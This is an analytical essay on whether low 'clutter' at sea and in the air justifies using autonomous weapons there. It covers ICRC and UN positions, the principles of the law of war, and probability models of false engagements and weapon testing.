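# Clutter and the acceptance of autonomous weapons: why empty seas and skies are treated differently from coasts and towns

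## What does clutter mean for a weapon that chooses its own targets?

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks individual targets without further human intervention. This definition covers some old and simple devices, such as a sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it. It also covers close-in weapon systems, the short-range automatic guns or missile launchers that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft in the last seconds before they reach a ship or base. Neither needs artificial intelligence (AI) to work.

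Armed forces have used weapons that choose their own targets at sea and in air defence for decades, with less controversy than the same autonomy would cause in a city. A common explanation is that open water and sky contain few civilians and few objects that a sensor could confuse with a target. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, discussed the "uncluttered" sea in 2015. Whether this explanation works depends a good deal on what "clutter" means, and people use the word for two different things.

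### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the mechanism that all these weapons share. After a person activates the weapon, it uses force whenever its sensor readings match a target profile, a set of sensed features such as speed, shape or radar signature. The sensors might measure heat, light, movement, weight, sound or radio signals. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, does not meet the definition.

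The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It expressly counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it.

Governments have been slower to agree. A United Nations group of experts adopted a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair reported in a machine-made transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The characterization is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. In another United Nations transcript, from shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that personnel who single out a particular enemy formation have determined the targets themselves. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which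 objects within that class to attack, the chair said, the system still counts as autonomous. The legal future of the text is open. The review conference in November gave governments two years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad for most purposes, since it groups landmines and missile interceptors with far more sophisticated machines. The breadth is useful for the argument about clutter, though, because most of the experience behind that argument comes from these old systems.

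### One automatic engagement, step by step

In an automatic engagement, sensor input triggers a single attack without a human decision about that particular target. A simplified example is a warship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles.

When an officer switches the gun to its automatic mode, they know roughly where the ship is, what traffic to expect and how long the gun will stay on, but not which object will set it off, or when. The ICRC treats this gap in knowledge as the source of most of the legal problems with autonomous weapons.

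In the next step, detection, radar energy bounces off an object and returns to the ship, and the system uses the echo to measure features such as distance, speed and heading. Software then compares those measurements with the target profile. For an anti-missile gun, the profile might be "small, fast, low and closing on the ship". Enemy missiles usually have these features, but any other object that has them will match the profile too.

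If there is a match, the gun fires. Any rounds that miss keep going, and a destroyed missile still falls somewhere.

A supervisor may be able to stop the sequence at any point before the shot, but how useful this is depends on the time available. A missile flying at about the speed of sound, 340 metres a second, would arrive about thirty seconds after the radar first picked it up ten kilometres away. Detection and comparison use up some of that time. In the remainder, the supervisor has to notice the alert, work out whether it is wrong and act. Against a slow boat, the supervisor might have many minutes.

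Military planners often divide an attack into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood point out that a machine can perform some of these and leave others to people. They worry much less about a system that automatically tracks a target a human has identified than about one that finds the target itself and then hands over the tracking. The system in the example does everything from finding to engaging.

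According to the ICRC, whether an autonomous weapon hits the correct object depends on how well its target profile fits the legal definition of a military target, how accurate its sensor is, how reliably its software and other parts trigger the strike, and how accurate the strike itself is. The weapon can fail on any one of these even if the others are sound, for example because the profile is too loose or because the radar cannot separate a missile from the waves beneath it.

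### Two senses of clutter

Clutter, in the broad sense, is everything in the area of operation that is not a target but can be mistaken for one, hide one or be harmed by an attack on one. This definition covers both wave crests and school buses, so the term needs to be divided into narrower categories.

Engineers use "clutter" to mean unwanted sensor returns or background, such as waves, terrain, birds or buildings, that hide targets or resemble them. Lawyers are concerned with civilian presence, which means any people and objects in the area that the law of war protects, whether or not the sensor confuses them with targets.

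Objects that resemble targets and the presence of civilians often occur together. A fishing boat near a port can look like an attack craft on radar, and it has a civilian crew. But either can also occur without the other.

On a stormy sea with no civilians within a hundred kilometres of a warship and its enemy, sensor clutter is severe. Waves reflect radar, and the software may mistake some of the echoes for a missile or lose a real missile among them. If the gun fires at a wave, it wastes ammunition, and if it misses a missile, the ship's crew may die, but neither error endangers civilians.

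A bus full of civilians might be the only vehicle on a straight desert road in clear weather. An autonomous weapon is active overhead, and its target profile for troop carriers describes a long, heavy, warm vehicle moving at road speed. The sensor has an almost perfect view of the bus, with sensor clutter close to zero. The bus matches the profile, and the clean signal makes the match more secure, even though everyone who could be harmed is a civilian.

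In a harder version of the bus case, the weapon correctly identifies the vehicle its users wanted to hit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target while it was carrying soldiers and a protected object afterwards. It looked the same throughout, so improving the sensor would not help.

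Sensor clutter and civilian presence therefore need different remedies. Engineers can reduce the effect of sensor clutter with better radar, better filtering or a second sensor of another type. To deal with civilian presence, somebody has to keep civilians out, choose another place or time, or restrict the weapon to targets that civilians do not resemble. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon whose target profile is the signature of a type of enemy submarine, but a weapon with a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could also attack civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

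Civilians can also be harmed when a weapon identifies its targets correctly. Lundgren and Wood mention debris from a destroyed target falling on inhabited areas. A missile interceptor above a city may kill people on the ground this way.

Mistakes also put friendly and neutral forces at risk. A friendly jet returning to its carrier flies fast towards the fleet, as an attacker would. A military patrol aircraft from a country outside the war may pass close by to observe. The weapon should attack neither, so the useful category is the non-target, meaning any object the weapon can detect but should not attack, whether civilian, neutral or friendly. An area with no civilians can still be full of non-targets, especially where a fleet and its own aircraft are operating.

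### Three legal principles

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has no treaty on autonomous weapons in general. Three of its general principles matter most for these weapons, and the ICRC explains how each applies.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature, but a bus can qualify only while soldiers are using it. Distinction also rules out indiscriminate attacks, which strike military and civilian objects alike because the attacker has not aimed, or cannot aim, at a specific military target. In an ICRC example similar to the desert road, activating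 a weapon against enemy troop carriers would be indiscriminate if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it.

Proportionality governs harm to civilians who are not the target, including harm from the falling debris of an interception. It allows some civilian harm, but prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker makes this judgement before the attack, based on what they can foresee.

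Precautions are the practical duties that go with the other two. Attackers must do everything feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to check that the target is military and to limit civilian harm, including through their choice of weapons and methods. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. This last duty makes the chance to abort legally important as well as practically useful.

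These principles mainly concern the presence of civilians, but sensor clutter also matters. The ICRC says people who use an autonomous weapon need to understand whether weather, darkness or enemy countermeasures might degrade its sensors, because otherwise they cannot tell what it will hit. It also holds that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree. If the ICRC is right, the officer who activates the weapon has to be satisfied in advance about every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is on. The legal assessment then has to include a forecast of what will be in the area, which would make an empty area appealing to a commander.

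### The argument in premises

The case for treating empty seas and skies differently can be set out in four steps.

1. In open seas and in the airspace around defended ships and bases, few non-targets are present.
2. So an autonomous weapon there will rarely make a mistake, and its mistakes will do little harm.
3. So nobody needs to verify the weapon's judgement in full.
4. So autonomy is acceptable there, and it is not acceptable in towns or littorals (coastal waters and the land and airspace beside them), where many non-targets are present.

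"Judgement" in the third step is shorthand for the output of the matching process. Lundgren and Wood argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a legally or ethically relevant sense. The ICRC likewise holds that the decision to attack always belongs to a human.

The first premise is a factual claim about places, so it needs a number, or at least a method, to support it. Testing it means asking how to measure clutter and whether the sea was in fact empty when navies accepted automatic engagement there.

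The second premise contains two claims, one about how often mistakes happen and one about how bad they are. A rare mistake can still be terrible if the only non-target in the area is an airliner. Testing the claim about frequency requires calculating how clutter changes the odds of hitting the wrong object. Both claims also have to be consistent with the record of what has gone wrong in coastal waters and shared airspace.

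The third premise moves the argument from facts to a standard of care. Full verification might mean that a person checks every target before the weapon fires, or that the weapon is tested against every kind of object it could meet. Whether an empty area excuses anyone from this depends partly on whether the law treats the absence of civilians as the deciding condition. If people rely on the area being empty instead of checking the weapon, someone also needs the authority to decide which areas qualify and for how long.

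The earlier premises support only the first half of the fourth step, that mistakes are tolerable where non-targets are few. The second half, that mistakes are intolerable wherever non-targets are many, also requires that nothing else, such as a narrower target profile or closer supervision, can make up for the number of non-targets. That premise can be tested against experience with automatic engagement on land and in towns.

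### Three strengths of the claim

People who appeal to clutter sometimes mean different things by it. The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where measures such as barriers keep them out. That practice is consistent with at least three claims of different strength.

One claim is that low clutter is necessary for autonomy to be acceptable. This would rule out autonomous weapons in towns and busy coastal waters, however good the weapons are. They could still be unacceptable in the open ocean if some other condition were not met. A single acceptable use in a cluttered place would refute the claim.

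Another claim is that low clutter is sufficient to make autonomy acceptable, whatever the weapon, its targets or its supervision. A counterexample would be an autonomous weapon that is unacceptable even in an empty place, for instance because its users cannot predict what it will do. Read literally, the four-step argument implies that low clutter is both sufficient and necessary, since it concludes that autonomy is acceptable in empty places and unacceptable in crowded ones.

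The weakest claim is that low clutter is one of several factors that count in favour of autonomy. Others include the type of target, how long the weapon is active, the size of the area and the supervisor's ability to intervene, and strength on some factors might make up for weakness on others. This claim is much harder to refute with a single case, but it gives a commander less guidance, because a commander can't tell from it how much clutter is too much until someone has specified how to weigh the factors against each other.

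## Does the law treat the absence of civilians as the deciding condition?

Under the law of war, the presence or absence of civilians does not by itself decide whether an attack is lawful. A commander has to take their presence into account when applying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but each of those rules also depends on other facts.

The ICRC wants a new treaty that would, among other limits, confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. Russia and the United States oppose a binding treaty and think existing law is enough. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the absence of civilians should be a necessary condition for using these weapons. Neither claims it is a sufficient condition, although the four-step argument about clutter works only if it is.

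### The ICRC's limits

In 2021, the ICRC asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommended combining limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use with a requirement that a supervisor be able to intervene.

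In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits on the situations in which autonomous weapons are used, "such as" limiting them to places without civilians or civilian objects. It also gave objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, only as an example of a limit on targets. An updated edition of its position paper is stricter on both. The ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, and it replaces "such as" with "namely" in the limit on situations. A government could have accepted the 2021 wording and still used autonomous weapons near civilians under some other limit, but the newer wording leaves much less room for that.

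The ICRC bases these limits on its view that the user, when activating the weapon, must take responsibility for every strike that might follow. It thinks users can do this only if a few strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. The absence of civilians helps a great deal, because no civilian vehicle can then match the target profile and a strike on the right target cannot hurt a bystander.

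The limits on time and area make it more likely that the place stays empty while the weapon is active. Suppose one fishing boat a day, on average, crosses a stretch of sea. The chance that one crosses during the ten minutes a gun is active is less than 1%, but one will almost certainly cross during the month a mine lies there. A claim that no civilians are present therefore means little unless it specifies an area and a period. If a boat does enter, a supervisor may notice it, and a cap on the number of strikes limits the damage.

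The commander also has to know that the area is empty. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. A map showing an empty desert would not be enough to meet that standard unless someone had checked that the area was in fact empty.

The ICRC is proposing new law, but it says its recommendations are grounded in existing rules and that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of the same limits. It also acknowledges that governments disagree about which limits the existing rules imply, which is one of its reasons for wanting a treaty.

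### What present practice can show

To support its case, the ICRC reported in October 2025 that militaries keep most autonomous weapons away from civilians and generally use them only against targets such as missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. It also reported that many of the weapons stay in one place, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene.

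This is decent evidence that the ICRC's limits are practicable. It is weaker evidence that the absence of civilians is what makes autonomy acceptable, because several conditions usually occur together. A typical ship's gun fires at missiles, over water, for a short time, with an operator watching. If militaries are comfortable with that, the reason could be the water, the missiles or the operator. Practice also becomes customary law only when governments follow it because they believe the law requires it, and a navy may keep its guns away from fishing boats for reasons other than legal duty.

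Mines are the major exception in the ICRC's account. Armed forces have used them much less restrictively, and the ICRC calls the consequences unacceptable. Governments responded with treaties. Because mines are simple autonomous weapons, those treaties are probably the best guide to how governments regulate autonomy specifically.

Treaties on mines have mostly regulated things other than the presence of civilians. The Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic contact mines at sea was meant to protect peaceful shipping, so its drafters did not think of the sea as empty. They required precautions for shipping and mines that became harmless once the side that laid them lost control of them, but they did not ban mines from all waters that civilian ships use. The 1996 rules on landmines call for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stay active. In 1997 a large majority of governments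 went further and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. A country that has joined that treaty may not lay one even in a desert that no civilian crosses, but it may still lay anti-vehicle mines.

Some weapons treaties restrict weapons according to where they are used. A 1980 protocol restricts the use of incendiary weapons within a concentration of civilians, and rules from 1996 similarly restrict booby traps in populated areas. Both are much looser than a requirement that no civilian be present.

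### The view that existing law is enough

According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that humans must control the weapons, but wanted each government to choose the form of control. It also argued that autonomy could reduce the harm war does.

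The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding rules and sought flexibility over the wording on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (2026). US policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgement. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye similarly said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

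On these governments' view, civilian presence is one of the circumstances a commander weighs under the general rules, and this seems to describe existing law correctly. The rule on proportionality assumes that civilians will sometimes be in danger, and it would be almost unnecessary if their mere presence made an attack unlawful.

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), the philosopher Maciek Zając argues against adding a stricter rule. He describes the law of war as a compromise between military necessity and humanitarian concern. On his view, anyone who wants to tighten the law because of one of these concerns is usually counting that concern twice. Applied without exception, this reasoning would also be an argument against the ban on anti-personnel mines, which tightened the general rules for one kind of weapon on humanitarian grounds. The ICRC replies that governments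 have repeatedly struck a separate balance for particular weapons, including some that the general rules did not forbid outright.

Relying on existing law is practical only if commanders have something definite to assess when they activate a weapon and apply the general rules. That is plausible for a gun that will be on for a few minutes and fires only at missiles. It is much less plausible for a weapon that will search a wide area for hours, because the commander's assessment may be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

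### Remote deserts, high seas and closed airspace

In 2013 Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of international law, defended autonomous weapons against critics who wanted to ban them. The critics argued that a machine unable to tell civilians from combatants was unlawful. Schmitt replied that such a machine could be used without endangering civilians where none were present, such as in an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert or from warships far from shipping routes. He concluded that the inability to identify civilians made some uses of the weapon unlawful, but not the weapon itself.

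Schmitt's argument refutes the claim that autonomous weapons can never be lawful, because one lawful use is enough to disprove it. It does not show that every use in a desert is lawful, or that the weapon may leave the desert. The ICRC's test for whether a weapon is unlawful in itself is whether it can be used lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets at all would pass only if its users really intended to keep it in empty places. Schmitt's argument therefore depends on somebody enforcing a restriction on where the weapon goes.

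Zając makes a similar argument about air combat. He accepts that defenders of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can comply with the law of war. But he describes opponents as claiming to know in advance that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, and one counterexample would defeat that claim.

Zając's counterexample is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed fighter that flies alongside crewed ones and might be able to attack other aircraft autonomously. It would operate only in airspace closed to civilian traffic, where every aircraft is military. He adds that the crew of a modern fighter cannot surrender during combat at long range. They can leave the fight only by bailing out, after which they are no longer in the aircraft. In a note he concedes that a transport or passenger aircraft might surrender by radio after an interception. His example therefore requires airspace that contains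 neither civilians nor anyone who has stopped fighting but still looks like a target.

Real airspace may not meet either condition. An airliner whose crew missed the notice could still be in the closed airspace, and whether declaring a zone changes the airliner's legal protection is a separate question. Medical aircraft may also need to cross the zone. Still, the example seems good enough for Zając's purpose, since he needs only one realistic case where the weapon would be lawful.

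Zając's case gives little support for skipping checks on a weapon because its environment is empty. He wants rigorous tests that realistically reproduce the intended environment and manner of use, and he thinks no autonomous weapon should be deployed without passing them. He expects many designs to fail, especially those built with machine learning. He says that use outside the zone, whether through a commander's decision or a malfunction, would most probably be a problem.

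### Protected people who are not civilians

Even if a commander were certain that no civilian was within a hundred kilometres, the law would still forbid attacks on enemy fighters who were *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they were wounded, sick or surrendering. At sea, the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 also protects shipwrecked sailors and hospital ships. The law generally forbids attacks on neutral ships too, unless they lose their protection, for example by taking part in enemy operations.

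Only some of these cases are a problem for the ICRC's condition. It requires an area to contain no civilians or civilian objects, and the law defines a civilian object as any object that is not a military objective. Hospital ships and neutral tankers are therefore civilian objects, so an area containing one does not qualify. A neutral frigate is arguably a civilian object too, even though it is a warship. The condition does not cover people who are out of the fight, such as wounded soldiers. They are still legally combatants, so an area full of them can be free of civilians.

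Even if the rule required the absence of everyone the law protects, not only civilians, an area could stop meeting it during an attack. A weapon's first strike may leave sailors in the water or wounded soldiers beside a burning vehicle, all of whom the law protects, and a weapon that can strike more than once would still be active. Commanders can't prevent this by clearing civilians from the area before the battle.

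How much this matters depends on the target profile. An anti-missile gun is unlikely to fire at a person in a life jacket, and the missiles it targets carry no one. For weapons that target people, the problem is severe anywhere. A person's status can change within seconds, and the ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender.

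The ICRC thinks an armed force might breach the rule against denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors) if it used such weapons in large numbers and they could not recognise surrender or injury. That would be as true in an empty desert as in a town, so the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people makes no exception for places without civilians.

Crewed warships and tanks are a harder case because their crews can surrender. The ICRC argues that objects which are military by nature are safer targets because their legal status is less variable. This is broadly right, but if a warship hauled down its flag, stopped its engines and signalled its surrender, a target profile based on the shape of its hull would match just as well as before. The same goes for a tank whose crew has climbed out with their hands up. Schmitt's examples were tanks in the desert and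 warships on the high seas, and an autonomous weapon might attack people who had surrendered in either place. The absence of civilians would not prevent this, though an alert supervisor or a sensor that recognised the signs of surrender could.

Low clutter does not seem sufficient, at least legally, to make the use of an autonomous weapon acceptable. The absence of civilians removes one large source of unlawful harm, but the duty to take precautions still applies.

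### Using autonomous weapons where civilians are present

It is less clear whether the law requires civilians to be absent. A warship with a crew of 200 might pass through a busy strait under threat of missile attack. If its close-in gun shot down a missile, debris might hit a fishing boat with three people aboard. The captain could reasonably judge that this possible harm was not excessive compared with saving the ship. Existing law would then allow the captain to switch on the automatic mode after taking all feasible precautions, such as preventing the gun from firing towards a harbour.

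The ICRC distrusts this kind of judgement partly because the expected harm and the military advantage both depend on when and where the weapon fires, which the user does not know in advance. The user also cannot always add up the advantages of separate strikes. If several loitering weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the user may assess each strike in light of the whole operation. If the strikes are unconnected, each must be justified on its own, so a commander could not excuse a risk to civilians by citing the general usefulness of keeping the weapon active.

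The assessment is even harder in towns, where military and civilian objects are mixed together and damage to infrastructure can harm people far from the strike. The ICRC adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. If another weapon would reduce harm to civilians by giving a human time to intervene, the attacker may have to use it instead.

These objections are strong against a weapon that roams over a wide area for a long time, but much weaker against the gun in the strait. The captain knows where the ship is, the gun is active only briefly, and few civilian objects behave like an anti-ship missile. So the ICRC's reasoning seems to support tighter limits as outcomes become harder to foresee, but not quite a flat rule that no civilian may be present.

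Read literally, a flat rule would also stop a city from using an autonomous system to intercept incoming rockets, even though the people at risk from the debris are the people the system protects. The 2021 wording could have allowed this use, but the newer wording would need an exception.

A flat rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present still has advantages. Commanders under pressure may be too ready to judge a risk to civilians acceptable, and it is easier to check afterwards whether civilians were present than whether an estimate of harm was reasonable. But the rule would also forbid some lawful and probably beneficial defences.

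Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, propose a middle course in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They grade human control on a scale. At one end, a person selects every target. Further along, a person approves or can veto the targets that the system selects. At the far end, the weapon attacks with no human involvement after activation. If-then rules would assign a level of control to each kind of use, according to the mission, its location and how the weapon works. The default would be strict control, and governments would have to agree on exceptions. Defence against incoming missiles and shells is a natural candidate for looser control, in which a person can veto targets.

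Under this model, an empty area could count in favour of looser control without being decisive. An unpredictable weapon would still be unacceptable there, and the presence of civilians would not automatically rule out a ship's gun. The general rules already work much like this, but the model gives commanders firmer guidance than a list of factors to weigh. Its weakness is that governments would have to agree on rules for many combinations of weapon and place.

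### The Geneva texts

The United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva, had a provisional draft by 18 December 2025. The *Rolling text* (2025) is looser than the ICRC's proposal. It contains several of the same limits but treats civilians differently.

| Subject | ICRC proposal | GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
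| Targets | Only objects that are military by nature | Limits on types of target; use only against "military objects" |
| Duration, area and number of strikes | Limits on all three | Limits or other restrictions on all three, plus a defined perimeter |
| Civilians | None present | Reduce the likelihood of harm to them |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely deactivation where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralization | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both |

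The draft restricts autonomous weapons to a perimeter and to military objects in order to protect civilians, but it does not require civilians to be absent. A government could draw the perimeter around part of a town and still comply if it limited the targets and could show that this reduced the likely harm. The draft also does not define "military objects", so a truck that soldiers had commandeered might qualify, although the ICRC would exclude it.

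The measures in the table's right-hand column are also things that governments "should" do. The draft's firmer language is more general. It would prohibit using these weapons if their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. An empty area would make that test easier to pass, but so might a narrow target profile or a short activation period.

Governments adopted the final version by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the group's chair, who had proposed stopping the clock the previous evening, gives the date as 4 September. Human Rights Watch calls the result significantly watered down. It says governments removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and ethical considerations, and that Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, told Reuters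 that the text had been substantially diluted in the last hours. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The chair's summary describes requirements for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility. Neither that summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions a requirement that civilians be absent, but both are too brief to show whether the text refers to civilian presence in some other way. Any such reference would have limited legal force because the text is non-binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" in it reflects obligations each state already has.

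The two-year mandate from the Review Conference in November 2026 leaves the question open. Seven governments, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules but did not succeed, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group may recommend a legal form for the instrument, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is among the options. The parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 could block a rule that confined autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

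## How does clutter change the odds of hitting the wrong object?

How often an autonomous weapon hits the wrong object depends as much on what it encounters as on how well it identifies targets. Even a fairly poor classifier will seldom attack a non-target if few appear. With enough non-targets around, most of the objects that an excellent classifier identifies as targets can be non-targets. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even though the test is accurate.

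The calculation needs three quantities. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the weapon classifies a given target as a target. The false-declaration rate, f, is the probability that it classifies a given non-target as a target. The clutter ratio, r, is the number of non-targets per target that come within the sensor's view while the weapon is active.

Suppose 100 targets come into view. The weapon engages 100·d of them. Over the same period 100·r non-targets appear, and it engages 100·f·r of those. The share of all engagements that strike non-targets is therefore

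share = f·r / (d + f·r)

A weapon with d = 0.95 and f = 0.01 engages, on average, 95 of every 100 targets and one of every 100 non-targets it encounters. If r is 0.1, there are ten non-targets for every 100 targets, so the weapon engages 0.1 non-targets for every 95 targets, and about 0.1% of its engagements are wrong. If r is 10, the same weapon engages ten non-targets for every 95 targets, and 9.5% of its engagements are wrong. If r is 1,000, it engages 1,000 non-targets for every 95 targets, and 91% are wrong.

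*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) models a flying munition that searches a battlefield with randomly scattered real and false targets and attacks the first object it classifies as a target. Dividing the paper's probability of a false attack by its probability of any attack gives the share of attacks that are false, which does not depend on how long the munition searches.

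Because r is a ratio, it also depends on how many targets there are. A warship might encounter one airliner a day and one hostile missile in ten years. Most people would call the sky around it empty, but r would be about 3,650, and 97% of engagements by the weapon described above would be mistakes. The American Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 had a similar problem, because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one.

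A second useful number is the expected count of wrong engagements, which is f times the number of non-targets. For the imaginary warship, it is one airliner every hundred days. Removing non-targets from the area lowers both this count and the share of engagements that are wrong. So does waiting to activate the weapon until an attack is likely, because the weapon is on for less time and a larger fraction of the objects it detects are hostile. An empty sky is therefore a stronger argument for switching a gun to automatic mode during a missile attack than for leaving it in that mode through a quiet year.

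### Trading tests for empty water

The formula also works in reverse. If a navy will tolerate a wrong share of s, the highest acceptable false-declaration rate is

f = d·s / (r·(1 − s))

With d still at 0.95 and s at 1%, f can be as high as about 0.1 when r is 0.1, but only about 0.00001 when r is 1,000.

Testers then have to show that the weapon meets the requirement. If its false-declaration rate is f, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−f·n). This falls to 5% when f·n is about 3. So if testers show the weapon n non-targets and it declares none a target, they can be 95% confident that f is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends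 it for samples above 30.

| Non-targets per target (r) | Wrong share if f = 0.01 | f needed for a 1% share | Error-free trials needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 30 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.00001 | about 300,000 |

A navy could fly 30 test passes in a few days, but 300,000 would take more than eight years at 100 a day. The trials would also be hard to pass, because a weapon whose true error rate only just met the requirement would have a 5% chance of completing them without an error. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true error rate about a quarter of the permitted one.

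A ten-thousandfold reduction in r cuts the testing required by the same factor, so restricting the environment can substitute for verifying the weapon. This is the strongest support for the third premise of the argument about clutter, that nobody needs to verify the weapon's judgement in full. Simulation and recorded sensor data could supply some of the extra trials needed when r is higher, but only if they resemble what the weapon will encounter.

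However, the navy now depends on its figure for r. Suppose it clears a weapon after 30 trials, for use where r is 0.1, and the weapon's true false-declaration rate is just under the permitted 0.1. If a fishing fleet then arrives and raises r to 10, about half of the weapon's engagements would hit non-targets. Nobody would have learned this from the trials, so the navy has to spend some of the effort it saved on testing on estimating r in the field and noticing when it changes.

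### Why a stricter threshold may not help

One way to make the weapon more cautious in crowded places is to require a closer match before it fires. This lowers f, but it also lowers d, because some real targets match imperfectly.

Kish and colleagues describe the trade-off with a curve that has a single quality parameter, c:

f = d / (c·(1 − d) + d)

A useless sensor has c = 1, which makes f equal to d, and a perfect one has an infinite c. They used c = 100 in all their examples. With that value, a threshold loose enough to catch 95% of targets would also accept about 16% of non-targets, and lowering f to 1% would mean missing half the targets. The weapon in the examples above, with d = 0.95 and f = 0.01, would need a c of about 1,900.

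In one example, there are ten false targets for every real one. With the threshold that gives the best chance of hitting a target, d is about 0.51, and the munition attacks a real target 79% of the time and a false one 16% of the time. If its users insist on no more than a 10% chance of a false attack, the best d drops to 0.29 and the chance of hitting a real target drops to 71%. The share of attacks that are wrong falls only from about 17% to about 12%, because much of the drop in false attacks comes from the munition attacking less often.

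On this curve, the share can't fall below r / (c + r), however strict the threshold. With c = 100, this floor is about 9% when r = 10 and about 91% when r = 1,000. Kish and colleagues adapted the curve from medical statistics, and a real sensor's curve might not have such a floor. Still, users can't assume that a strict enough threshold will make a given weapon safe in a crowded area. They need a better sensor or a less crowded area.

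### A weapon with one shot

A ship's gun that fires at a wave can fire again at the missile behind it, but a search munition that dives on the wrong truck destroys itself and can't attack again. Clutter therefore makes the munition less likely to hit its intended target, as well as endangering whatever it hits instead, which gives armed forces a military reason to care about false targets.

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, derived the effect for a munition that sweeps an area A containing one real target. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, and false targets lie around it at random with an average density α (Jacques uses this letter for the rate of false attacks, while Kish and colleagues use it for density, as here). If the munition attacked every object that it misclassified, it would make on average

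x = f·α·A

false attacks over the whole area. It has only one shot, so to reach the target it must first get past every false target on the way. If the target lies a fraction u of the way through the search, the chance of getting that far without a false attack is e^(−x·u). Averaging this over every possible position of the target, from u = 0 to u = 1, gives (1 − e^(−x))/x. The munition then still has to recognise the target, so the chance of a correct attack is

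d·(1 − e^(−x)) / x

The rest of the probability divides between attacking a false target and finishing the search without attacking anything. If d is 0.9 and f is 0.01, the results are:

| False targets in the area | x | Correct attack | False attack | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| 500 | 5 | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |

A munition that correctly rejects 99 out of 100 false targets is more likely than not to succeed among 100 of them, and very likely to fail among 500. Jacques calls the rate of false attacks the most critical factor in how well these munitions work. He adds that the rate depends on the target and the terrain, and would be much lower when the munition is looking for a missile launcher in the desert than when it is looking for a command van near a highway intersection.

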